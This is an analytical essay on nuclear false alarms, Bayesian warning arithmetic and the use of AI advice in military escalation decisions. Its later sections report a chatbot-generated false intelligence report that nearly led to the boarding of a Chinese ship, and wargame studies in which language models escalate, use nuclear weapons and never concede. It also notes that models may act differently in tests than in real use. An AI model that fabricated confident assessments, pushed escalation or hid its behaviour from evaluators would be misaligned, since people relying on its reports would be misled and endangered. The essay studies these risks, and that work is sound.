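Suppose, with invented figures, that a warning system assesses the evidence a million times for every real attack. The system detects 99 percent of attacks, and it raises a false alarm in one of every 10,000 assessments when there is no attack. A million assessments will produce about one true alarm and 100 false ones, so an alarm has about a 1 percent chance of being real, even though the system is right 99.99 percent of the time.

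Bayes' rule gives the general result. If *b* is the base rate of attacks, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the chance that an alarm is real is

*b·d / (b·d + (1 − b)·f)*

A crisis raises *b*. If attacks become a hundred times more likely, rising to one per 10,000 assessments, the same alarm is correct about half the time. At one per 1,000, it is correct 91 percent of the time.

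A crisis also makes false alarms more dangerous, because they occur as often as before but people now have good reason to believe them. People may also overestimate the base rate of attacks. If leaders put it at one in 1,000 when it is really one in a million, they will be 91 percent sure that an alarm is real when the chance is 1 percent.

Soviet leaders may have made this mistake in the early 1980s. *Skepticism*, a web page about the Soviet false alarm of 1983, quotes Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain. Gordievsky said that colleagues abroad reported signs of a coming American attack because Moscow had ordered them to, although none of those he met believed an attack was coming.

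### The threshold for acting

Even a 1 percent chance of attack can justify some responses. Let *p* be the chance that the attack is real, L1 the loss from acting on a false alarm, and L2 the loss from ignoring a real one. The expected loss is (1 − *p*)·L1 for acting and *p*·L2 for waiting. Acting is therefore better when *p*·L2 is greater than (1 − *p*)·L1, which is the same as

*p > L1 / (L1 + L2)*

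The threshold is 50 percent if the two losses are equal, and 99 percent if acting wrongly is 99 times as bad as waiting wrongly.

In 1980 the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the US nuclear bombers, sent crews to their aircraft at any sign of a missile attack. Responding to a false alarm did little harm, while ignoring a real attack could have meant losing the bombers on the ground. If that loss is a thousand times worse, crews should respond whenever the chance of a real attack is above about 0.1 percent, and an alarm with a 1 percent chance of being real is well above that. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, gave President Carter much the same justification in *False Missile Alerts* (1980). He explained that the bombers no longer flew on constant airborne alert, so SAC had to ready them on any warning, however unlikely.

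Launching missiles has a far higher threshold, because L1 is then an unnecessary nuclear war. L2 is also smaller than it first appears. A launch would not stop missiles already on their way, so L2 includes only what a country would lose by waiting. If most of its forces could survive and retaliate later, that is very little. But if leaders fear that a first strike would destroy their forces, or kill everyone who could order a response, L2 grows and the threshold falls. With L1 at 100, the threshold is 99 percent if waiting costs 1, and 80 percent if it costs 25. A leader who is 91 percent sure of an attack would hold fire in the first case and launch in the second. (Someone who thinks that retaliation serves no purpose would set L2 at zero and never launch.)

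A government can therefore reduce the danger of false alarms without making its warning system more accurate. William Odom, a military aide in the White House, proposed this in *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies* in June 1980. He wanted the United States to be able to ride out a very large attack and respond when the president chose, instead of in "the five or ten minutes provided by NORAD", the joint US and Canadian command that ran the warning system. American planning had recently moved in the other direction. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the nuclear strategy specialist Bruce Blair thought that safeguards weakened in the late 1970s, when war plans began to include launching missiles while under attack.

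### November 1979: a realistic test

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon's command centre showed a massive Soviet missile attack. The data were simulated and had somehow passed from a computer test into the live warning display. Journalists reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape, but the National Security Archive calls this account a distortion, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the exact failure could not be reproduced.

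Because the simulation resembled a real attack, NORAD's staff could not immediately tell from the display that it was false, and they and the other command centres had to check other sources. According to Brown's account, which Odom (1979) forwarded to the White House in *NORAD False Alarm*, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed within a minute that the warning satellites were working normally but showed no launches. The radars had also detected none of the more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on the display. SAC and the Pentagon could see this because they received some sensor data directly rather than through NORAD.

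Brown wrote that senior officers on an emergency call, known as a Threat Assessment Conference, judged the warning false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that NORAD took eight minutes to reach its assessment.

These doubts reached the White House after the alarm did. In memoirs quoted by the National Security Archive, Robert Gates, a former CIA director, recounts what Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, told him. Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, then called back to report 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back, and was a minute from calling Carter when Odom rang again to say that other systems showed no launches.

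Accounts conflict on how far American forces reacted. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard. Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* states that bomber crews went to their aircraft and missile crews went on heightened alert. Brown wrote within two weeks of the event and had access to the records, but he also had an interest in reassuring the president.

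### June 1980: a faulty chip

NORAD checked its lines to other command posts by constantly sending them messages in the format of an attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. In late May 1980, a 46-cent circuit began to replace some of the zeros with 2s. On 28 May, SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and nobody raised the alert.

The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memo from Brown to Carter, describes what followed on 3 June. SAC's screen showed two submarine-launched missiles and then 200. In less than two minutes, SAC ordered bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. Six minutes after the first false reading, the screen showed 2,020 missiles. Six minutes later, the Pentagon's screen showed 200 missiles and, soon afterwards, 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly already hit the United States.

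*Recent False Alerts From the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a 1980 report by Senators Hart and Goldwater, found that every command post had concluded within minutes that the data were false. No satellite or radar had detected a launch, the numbers did not develop as they would in an attack, and different command posts saw different numbers. NORAD's own screen stayed clear because its data took another route, and its officers could not see what the other command posts were receiving. In the first moments of the 1979 alert, the only one of these clues available was that no sensor had detected a launch.

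Despite these doubts, the alert lasted about half an hour. The Pentagon's duty officer even raised it to a Threat Assessment Conference, which led a command aircraft in the Pacific to take off. Hart and Goldwater say the officer did this to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), which reconstructs the night minute by minute, argues that this explanation is too generous and that officers followed their checklists when they could have ended the alert much sooner.

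On 6 June, NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault when SAC's screen again showed an attack, and SAC again sent its crews to their aircraft. SAC's threshold for sending them was so low that the decision was defensible, even though the system was known to be unreliable. It is harder to justify keeping the alert going for 13 minutes after the other command centres had ended their conference.

Hart and Goldwater insisted that the United States had not come close to nuclear war, because people had evaluated the data correctly. But *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, concluded that the recent false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis". That could be true even if no American officer was close to launching a missile, because the Soviet Union might have noticed the alerts and responded with alerts of its own. Reporters asked the Pentagon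 about such a chain reaction, and an unnamed official would not rule it out.

Brown told Carter in mid-June that human safeguards would catch every false alert. In an earlier memo, he had worried that repeated false alarms could lead people to ignore a real one. Greater scepticism could help people catch false alerts, but it could also make them more likely to dismiss a real one.

### September 1983: Stanislav Petrov

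Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of a bunker near Moscow where staff checked warnings from Soviet satellites. The computer reported the launch of one American missile, then four more. Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false. Unlike the American cases, this one is known mainly from Petrov's later interviews.

Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, think that high clouds over a missile base in Montana reflected sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensors, where it looked like rocket exhaust. The sun, the base and the satellite were in line, as can happen near the equinox. Soviet engineers had chosen the satellite's viewing angle to keep out background sunlight, and the system had joined the command network only that year. If this reconstruction is right, the error came from a rare alignment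 that the designers had not foreseen, as we would expect from the third premise of the argument about decision aids.

Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* gives three reasons for Petrov's disbelief: the United States would have attacked with far more than five missiles, the satellites were not trustworthy, and ground radar showed nothing. The radar evidence was weaker than it sounds. According to Forden and colleagues, radar could give about 15 minutes' warning and satellites about 30, so radar would not have detected a real missile until about 15 minutes after launch. Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* reports that Petrov decided in less than five minutes, so the radar screens would have been empty even in a real attack. The BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* adds that another group of operators had registered no missiles, but they were only a support service.

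Petrov's remaining evidence was the small number of missiles and his knowledge of the system's flaws. Both were sensible grounds for doubt that the computer had not taken into account. But a rule that nobody starts a war with five missiles would not have identified the November 1979 warning as false, because that warning showed hundreds. Soviet planners also feared that the United States might begin with a few missiles aimed at the Soviet leadership, and the rule could have led an officer to dismiss such an attack. Peace Magazine describes Petrov's decision as largely a guess.

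It is also doubtful that Petrov alone prevented a nuclear war. The alarm had already gone automatically to the general staff, so he could only advise them not to believe it. According to *Skepticism*, Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that no single person could have started or prevented a nuclear war, because a launch required confirmation from several systems. Soviet forces were also organised mainly to retaliate after absorbing an attack, and would probably have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Blair, however, described the Soviet system at the time as nervous, expecting an attack and ready to retaliate very quickly. Russia's mission had reason to make the system sound safe, and nobody can now test what the Soviet leadership would have done.

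Petrov's decision is good evidence that operators do not always defer to a computer, but it does not prove that human judgement is enough. He had little evidence to go on, and another officer with the same screens might have confirmed the alarm. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* similarly concludes that human operators, including those who might one day face an assessment produced by AI, are necessary but guarantee little if their procedures and assumptions point towards an attack.

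### Independent confirmation

American officers could do better than guess because they could compare data from different kinds of sensor. Satellites detect the heat of a rocket motor, while radars track the missile itself. Sunlight on a cloud might set off an infrared sensor, but it would not produce a radar track. Defenders of automated warning can therefore argue that the remedy for false alarms is better sensors and more cross-checking, not less reliance on machines.

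The arithmetic supports them. Suppose the imaginary warning system had a second sensor with the same error rates, and the two sensors erred independently.

| Base rate of attack | Chance that an alarm from one sensor is real | If the second sensor stays silent | If the second sensor agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 0.01% | 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 1% | 99.99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 91% | 9% | over 99.99% |

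Even in a crisis, one sensor's alarm can be more likely to be false than real if a second working sensor detects nothing. An alarm from both sensors is just as informative, but only if their errors are independent. By the joint-failure formula, a correlation of just 0.1 between the sensors' false alarms would reduce the 99 percent probability of attack in the top row to about 9 percent.

The sensors were not at fault in 1979 or 1980, so more accurate ones would have made no difference. Their data helped because it reached SAC and the Pentagon by a separate route. The repairs made better use of this route by requiring SAC's duty officer, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's warnings with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers. NORAD began to display its outgoing messages to its own officers and stopped using the attack format to test its lines. It also moved software testing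 to a separate site, at a cost of $16 million. The Soviet Union apparently added a satellite that watched the American missile fields from a different angle, so that sunlight could not blind both views at once. Even so, GAO found in 1985 that NORAD's false events had not stopped.

Confirmation also takes time. A leader who waits for radar to confirm a satellite warning may use up half of the 30 minutes a land-based missile takes to arrive. A missile from a submarine could arrive sooner. Leaders who fear losing their forces to a first strike therefore have the most reason not to wait.

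A less obvious drawback of greater accuracy is that people have more reason to believe the false alarms that remain. Suppose that engineers reduce the false-alarm rate from one in 10,000 to one in 10 million, and that leaders will launch if an attack is more than 80 percent likely. If one assessment in a million coincides with a real attack, an alarm from the old system was only 1 percent likely to be real, so it could not have led to a launch on its own. An alarm from the new system is 91 percent likely to be real. In ten million assessments, the leaders would respond to about ten real attacks and launch once by mistake. The new system raises a thousandth as many false alarms, but it causes a mistaken launch that the old one would not have caused. With forces that can survive an attack, leaders would avoid this mistake by raising their threshold above 91 percent.

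### Reasoning from averted disasters

Every known false warning of nuclear attack has ended without a nuclear war. This record is limited evidence that the risk was small, because a warning that led to a full nuclear war might have left nobody to write about it.

Three harmless endings would be weak evidence even without this selection problem. If each warning had carried a one-in-ten chance of a mistaken launch, there would still have been a 73 percent chance that all three ended harmlessly.

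Another kind of selection exaggerates the danger, because people remember the dramatic warnings and forget the thousands that duty officers dismissed. Hart and Goldwater counted them all for the 18 months to June 1980. Command posts held 3,703 routine conferences about sensor readings, and another 147 about possible threats to North America. Four incidents reached a Threat Assessment Conference, and none reached the level above, which would have brought in the president. The four included the warnings of November 1979 and 3 June 1980. In the other two, the sensors had detected something real, a rocket body falling from orbit in one and a Soviet training launch with an ambiguous path in the other. A second sensor could have confirmed that these objects existed without settling whether they were a threat.

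Judging by the counts, the lower levels seem to have stopped nearly every false warning. We can't tell from the counts what a president would have decided, because no warning got that far. None of the four came during a direct confrontation like the Cuban missile crisis. According to the National Security Archive, Scott Sagan, a Stanford professor who studied these incidents, argued that officials might have launched bombers, or done worse, if a false alert had coincided with Soviet missile tests or serious political tension.

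The record also contains no real attack, so it can't be used to estimate how often officers would miss one. An officer who had dismissed every warning without looking at the data would have been right every time. In 1980, Hart and Goldwater praised the crews for recognising false data, but asked whether the same crews could have dealt with a real attack that began with stray and erroneous readings.

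## AI advice in escalation decisions

The duty officers of 1979 and 1980 had to work out whether missiles were in the air, a factual question that would have been settled within half an hour. Many escalation decisions also depend on what a rival intends and how it would react, which no sensor can measure. Militaries now use language models to prepare some of the intelligence behind such decisions. According to CNN, a false report written with the help of a language model nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship in spring 2026.

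### Beyond identification

Whether an aircraft is friendly or hostile doesn't depend on what the crew watching it decides, but a rival's reaction to a boarding lies in the future and depends partly on how the boarding goes. According to Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, British targeting doctrine gives these two kinds of question to different people. A legal adviser considers whether forces could lawfully strike a target, and a policy adviser considers whether they should. Summers points out that no fixed rule settles whether to carry out a lawful strike. Such a strike can still split a coalition or anger a country whose support a peace settlement will need.

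Developers can test an aircraft classifier on thousands of images with known answers, but nobody has a comparable test set for crises. Few crises have occurred, and each shows the result of only one choice. If a government boards a ship and the rival only protests, nobody learns whether waiting would have been better, or whether boarding it a month later would have led to shooting. The premise that the aid errs less often than people can therefore be tested for parts of the work, such as reading a cargo manifest, but not for advice on whether to board or wait, where average accuracy has no agreed meaning.

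The opponent also has more ways to interfere. Besides jamming radars and imitating friendly signals, it can plant documents and falsify shipping records. If a language model draws on public sources, its inputs will include some material the opponent has published. The opponent may also see aircraft sent to support a boarding and take them for the start of an attack.

Finally, a Patriot operator sees the computer's label directly, while a commander in a crisis often reads a summary of a summary. Suppose an analyst writes that a finding is doubtful, and each of the five people who pass it on has an 80 percent chance of keeping that warning. The commander will see the warning only about a third of the time. The rest of the time, the finding will look far more certain than it was, even if nobody made a factual mistake.

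### The Chinese ship

Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Their account relies on anonymous sources, and the Pentagon did not answer CNN's questions.

The error began when an analyst at Special Operations Command, which oversees US special forces, gave a chatbot intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest (Ynet, *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, 2026, retelling CNN's account). The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other transmissions) and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial or a government product.

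The analyst used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, then circulated it. The familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product, according to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026). US forces began to prepare an interception.

CNN's four sources did not all confirm every detail. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reprints CNN's key paragraphs, which attribute the plans to intercept the ship to all four sources. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board. One of those two and one other source said military aircraft were in the air. Only one source said the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war." Ynet wrongly attributes the details about the boarding party and the aircraft to all four.

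Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely and found that the analyst had used AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They called the operation off. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) points out that CNN's account also leaves unclear how the officials discovered the error. They may have been following a rule that someone must trace the evidence before any boarding, in which case the rule worked, though very late. But if they found the error only because one officer happened to be suspicious, the next false report might get through.

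### How much was the AI's fault?

Intelligence errors also happen without AI advice. In 1993 the United States wrongly accused the Chinese freighter Yinhe of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship waited at sea for weeks while the governments argued, and an inspection in a Saudi port then found no such chemicals. The accusation damaged relations, but both governments had time to agree on an inspection, and nobody boarded the ship by force.

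Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs the crisis simulation programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, makes a similar point from experience as an Air Force intelligence officer. "Before AI, we always had bad intel officers," Schneider told Keating. Such officers do not explain how uncertain their sources are, or even ask where the data came from. Schneider thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment while knowing less about what it is based on.

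The second use of AI in the ship case may have mattered as much as the first. A well-formatted intelligence report used to take an analyst some hours, and a reader could reasonably infer from the format that somebody had thought about the contents. Now that a chatbot can produce the format in seconds, that inference is no longer sound. Readers who have not adjusted will trust a hasty report as much as a careful one.

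Very few ships carry parts for nuclear weapons, so most alarms about such cargo would be false even if the tool were accurate. Warnings of nuclear attack have the same problem. An alarm would be much more likely to be correct if the analyst already had good reason to suspect this particular ship, but CNN's account, as others relay it, includes no such reason.

Keating calls the incident a textbook example of automation bias. That is plausible, but the strict definition requires the analyst to have had evidence against the chatbot's answer. The intelligence about the manifest may have contradicted that answer, or it may have been too ambiguous to show that it was wrong. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes the mistaken identification to the analyst, while CNN attributes it to the chatbot. Both can be right, since the analyst adopted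 the chatbot's answer and circulated it.

The officers who received the report are less clearly an example of the bias, because they apparently did not know that AI had produced it. They trusted a colleague's report, as staff officers routinely have to do. A warning to be sceptical of AI would not have helped them unless somebody had labelled the report as AI-generated.

The commanders probably had time to check. A cargo ship sailing at 15 knots covers 90 nautical miles in six hours, so a delay that long would rarely have let it escape. Unlike a battery crew that believes a missile is coming, they could have reduced the risk of waiting by following the ship while analysts rechecked the manifest. The case is therefore weak evidence that crises leave no time for verification. The officials who did verify the report found the error before anyone boarded.

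One incident also can't show whether AI makes such reports more or less accurate on average. That would require figures nobody has published: how many AI-assisted reports circulated in the same months, how many were wrong, and how often analysts working without AI made similar mistakes.

### Reactions

Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence to let their inspectors general investigate the aborted operation, the strike on the school in Minab and any similar failures that the government had not disclosed (IANS, *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, 2026). The senators relied on press reports and wrote of "potential AI-hallucination", meaning output that a model has made up, so their letter does not independently confirm CNN's account.

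They also wrote that no circulated intelligence product should contain errors generated by AI, especially when it might prompt action against a nuclear-armed country. The aim is hard to dispute, but requiring zero errors would exclude any tool that is ever wrong, and human analysts could not meet that standard either. Current practice is far from it. According to Schuler, CNN found that military and intelligence organisations use different systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying what an AI produces.

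China's first public reaction came from state media and academics. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes analysts who called for the two countries to cooperate on AI safety. One of them, Shen Yi of Fudan University, acknowledged that AI can shorten analysis and improve target identification, but warned of the risks of putting speed ahead of verification. This reaction was milder than one might expect after a near-boarding, though it does not show how Beijing would have responded to an actual boarding.

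### Language models as wargame players

Researchers can repeat a crisis many times in a wargame, which they can't do with a historical crisis. In most of the experiments with language models, however, the model makes the decisions itself instead of advising a person.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) simulated a world of eight fictional countries, all run by the same language model. In each of 14 turns, every country chose from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack, and a separate model described the consequences. The study tested five models available at the time, with simulations that began from a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack. All five models tended to escalate in ways that were hard to predict, and countries built up their arms even when the simulation began without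 a conflict. In rare cases, countries launched nuclear attacks.

The experiment had no human players, so it can't show that the models were more warlike than people would have been in the same game. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with people. In that study, 214 national security experts played through a fictional crisis between the United States and China in teams, and language models simulated the same teams. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts' but could be more aggressive, and they differed significantly on particular actions.

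When the researchers asked a model to simulate the discussion within a team, the imaginary players agreed with one another too readily. It also made no significant difference whether the researchers described the players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths. A commander who used such a model as a substitute staff and asked for a range of opinions might have received the same opinion from several simulated advisers. The models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

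In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) used more recent models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each played the leader of a nuclear power against another model, and could announce one move and make another. In 20 of the 21 games (95 percent), at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. Full-scale nuclear attack was much rarer. No model chose to give in, although some reduced the level of violence. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline.

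The deadline result is the most useful for real crises, because it suggests that a model may behave differently under urgency than in a relaxed test. The 95 percent figure calls for more caution, because no lives were at stake in the games, the available moves included nuclear ones, and Payne had no human players for comparison. Twenty-one games between three models are also a small sample of the crises that could occur.

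### From player to adviser

No language model advised a human player in any of these three experiments. An adviser's preferences affect the outcome only if somebody follows them. Suppose that a leader alone would escalate in a share *h* of crises, and that the model recommends escalation in a share *q*. When the two disagree, the leader adopts the model's choice with probability *s*. If the model's recommendation is unrelated to the leader's own inclination, the leader with an adviser escalates at the rate

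*h + s(q − h)*

Advice moves the leader's escalation rate a fraction *s* of the way towards the rate at which the model recommends escalation. *s* might be 20 percent, the rate at which people in the *Beyond AI advice* data gave up a correct first choice for wrong advice. In that case, a leader who would escalate in 10 percent of crises without advice would escalate in 20 percent if the model recommends it 60 percent of the time, and in 9 percent if the model recommends it 5 percent of the time.

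A model's persuasiveness can matter more than its aggression. A model that recommends escalation in 95 percent of crises, but persuades the leader in only 2 percent of disagreements, raises the escalation rate from 10 to about 12 percent. One that recommends escalation in 30 percent of crises and persuades the leader in half of disagreements raises it to 20 percent. Wargames between models roughly measure how often a model recommends escalation (*q*), but not how often it persuades a leader who disagrees (*s*).

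The formula omits several factors. Escalation is sometimes the right choice, so a higher rate does not necessarily mean more errors. Leaders may also accept advice to act more readily than advice to wait, or the reverse. And a model can influence a leader without recommending anything, through the facts its summary includes or omits. In the ship case, no one has reported that the chatbot proposed a boarding. It supplied false information, and people drew a conclusion that might have been reasonable if the information had been true.

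An experiment could measure the effect of advice directly by putting human teams in the same crisis and randomly giving some of them a model's recommendations and others none. Some of the advice would have to be hawkish and some cautious, because otherwise the experiment could not separate the effect of having AI from the effect of what it recommends. The aircraft identification experiments used a similar method, but their task had a right answer.

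### Faster mistakes or more options

Critics of AI advice worry more that people will act on its output too soon than that a machine will start a war. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI could give leaders false confidence in the information that shapes their view of a crisis. It urges governments to examine conventional sensors and intelligence as well as the nuclear command system. The ship incident supports this wider scope, because the false report began far from any nuclear command post but still concerned a nuclear-armed rival.

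*Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, also covers risks outside command systems, including AI that could help one country find and threaten another's nuclear forces. This is dangerous even if the AI makes no errors, because leaders who believe that a rival can now locate their submarines or mobile launchers are more willing to launch on a warning.

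The case for using AI advice in escalation decisions is that it gives people more time and information. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that AI can handle technical details, leaving commanders freer to think about strategic choices. Kahn also doubts that adding human control always makes a system safer. For example, Navy pilots keep their hands off the stick during F/A-18 catapult launches because the flight computer performs better without their input. But Kahn also warns that over-reliance on AI could lead to unintended escalation, and that merely placing a person in front of a machine gives a false sense of security.

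The catapult example both supports the argument and shows its limits. Engineers can test a catapult launch thousands of times and know when it has gone wrong, and they could test a tool that reads manifests almost as thoroughly. They could not test advice on how Beijing would react to a boarding in the same way, so a good record at reading manifests is a poor reason to trust that advice.

Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher on technology and security, proposes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) weighing the benefits and drawbacks of using AI in the nuclear field. The balance will differ between uses. A model that searches for innocent explanations of suspicious cargo can lead officials to dismiss a true report, but it gives them reasons they can check. A model that summarises all the intelligence into one conclusion saves more time but shows officials less of the evidence.

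Much of the disagreement is about how commanders use the time that AI saves. Suppose it cuts ten hours of analysis to one. If the operation stays on its original schedule, staff have nine more hours to look for mistakes. If commanders bring it forward by nine hours, staff have no extra time to check. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy aims to make the US military an "AI-first" force and, according to Schuler, emphasises speed. Summers thinks Western militaries' current human oversight cannot work when targeting happens at machine speed, and wants allied governments to agree in advance on which judgements to reserve for humans and to use the same technology to improve oversight.

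A longer list of options can still be narrow. If a model offers a president ten responses and all ten involve force, the president has more options than a staff of three might produce, but not a broader range. Payne's models never gave in, which is a reason to check for this. The fault is easier to correct than a bias nobody has noticed, because advisers can ask the model directly for peaceful responses, which a tired staff might overlook.

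### What the 2024 statement covers

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Keating describes the purpose as denying AI systems the authority to launch. The leaders also spoke of developing military AI prudently, but they set no rules for doing so. The statement is a political commitment with no means of verification.

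The statement covers who makes the final decision, but not the information that person relies on. A president who orders a launch because of a false AI-written assessment has still made the decision, as has an officer who believes a mistaken warning or a leader who picks from options drawn up by a model. The statement also applies only to nuclear weapons, while a war between nuclear powers could begin with a conventional act such as boarding a ship. Neither country would have violated the statement if the boarding had gone ahead in 2026.

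The Pentagon's 2022 *Nuclear Posture Review* went further, promising a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing or executing a president's decision on nuclear use. But the ship report would have met that requirement too, because a human analyst asked the question, accepted the answer and sent it on.

Extending the US-Chinese commitment to cover AI advice would be difficult. Only a few people and systems have launch authority, whereas thousands of analysts produce advice using ordinary software, and neither government could inspect how the other prepares its intelligence. Both also have reasons to want AI's help. A narrower agreement might be more practical, such as one requiring each side to contact the other before boarding a ship it suspects of carrying nuclear cargo. Neither side would have to reveal the source of its suspicion, and such an agreement would have given China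 a chance to dispute the chatbot's answer.

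## Testing for rare errors, and safeguards that reduce them

A military can test an aid before a crisis to estimate how often it makes catastrophic errors, but ordinary tests reveal common errors much faster than rare ones. An aid can pass thousands of trials and still fail often enough to shoot down friendly aircraft in a war.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose an aid fails on a share *p* of cases and the trials are independent. The chance that it completes *n* trials without a failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean record would be only 5 percent likely. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives approximately

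*p = 3/n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 3,000 clean trials, testers can therefore be 95 percent confident only that the aid fails less than once in 1,000 cases. If one of the trials had failed, the bound would be about 4.7/*n*.

In the 2003 war, Patriots wrongly engaged two friendly flights, a rate of one in 20,500. An aid that wrongly engaged one in 1,000 would have engaged about 41. To show that an aid does better than the Patriots did, testers would need about 61,500 trials without a wrongful engagement.

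Testing on an ordinary mix of cases makes the problem worse. In the imaginary air-defence unit, only one track in 100 was unusual, so 3,000 typical trials would include about 30 unusual tracks. Even if the aid got all 30 right, the upper bound on its error rate for such tracks would be about 10 percent, the same as the error rate of people working unaided. The trials therefore could not show that the aid was better than people on the tracks where errors are catastrophic.

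Trials are also often less independent than they look. A test centre might run 30 scenarios 100 times each, changing the weather or starting positions between runs. If the correlation between runs of the same scenario is 0.1, the 3,000 runs provide only about as much information as 275 independent trials, and the bound rises from 0.1 percent to about 1.1 percent.

Running more trials can't show how an aid handles a kind of case that the test leaves out, and an enemy has every reason to create such cases. If they make up 1 percent of the cases in a crisis and the aid gets half of them wrong, it fails once in 200 cases. That is five times the upper bound of 1 in 1,000 that 3,000 trials without an error seemed to establish.

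Language models may also behave differently in tests than in real use. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models have become more likely to distinguish the two, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. Similarly, a model that recommends restraint in a test might not do so in a crisis, although the report's warning does not concern mislabelled aircraft.

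After every software update, testers must also decide how much the old trials still count. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), Directive 3000.09, requires new tests after changes to a weapon and evidence that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. These requirements conflict when the errors are rare, because a correction that takes a day leaves no time for another 61,500 trials.

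### Better tests

Testers can learn more from the same 3,000 trials by deliberately choosing which cases to test. A standard rule in survey sampling is to divide the trials among types of case in proportion to the product of how common each type is, how harmful an error would be and how widely the results vary. If a shootdown is a thousand times worse than a wrong label that somebody corrects in time, and the results vary about equally, roughly nine in ten trials should use unusual tracks. If those 2,700 trials produced no errors, the upper bound on the error rate for unusual tracks would fall from 10 percent to about 0.1 percent.

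Testers should then report the error rate for each type separately and put the rates into the expected-loss formula, along with the number of cases of each type they expect in a crisis. They also have to identify the types in advance. Records of past accidents and near misses are a good source because they include failures few engineers would think of, such as a cruiser's IFF system displaying stale replies.

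A commander needs to know both the aid's error rate and *g*, the chance that the operator accepts a false "hostile", because the danger to friendly tracks depends on both. Testers can estimate *g* by planting errors in the aid's output during an exercise. If a crew accepts four of 40 planted errors, the estimate is 10 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 3 to 24 percent. Testers should also count how often the crew rejects correct warnings, because a crew that rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

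Airports already test their screeners by inserting fake images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. Errors planted in a decision aid's output can test its users in the same way, but they can make people look more vigilant than they are if they are too frequent or too obvious. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30 percent when only one picture in a hundred did. To avoid errors that are too obvious, it is better to replay mistakes the aid has really made. Realistic tests are slow, since a test with 40 errors takes 40 shifts if only one error is planted per shift.

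The Pentagon's independent test office might struggle to afford this. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, but the Senate bill would make the office responsible for checking that autonomous weapons work in realistic conditions.

### Getting people to check

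If a test shows that crews accept too many of the aid's errors, one remedy is to hide its advice until the operator has recorded a judgement. The operator then has to look at the evidence, and any disagreement with the aid becomes obvious. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos asked 199 people to choose healthier ingredients for meals with an AI's help. Some had to answer first, wait for the advice or request it, while others saw the advice and an explanation at once. People followed wrong advice less often with the designs that delayed it, but they liked the most effective designs least.

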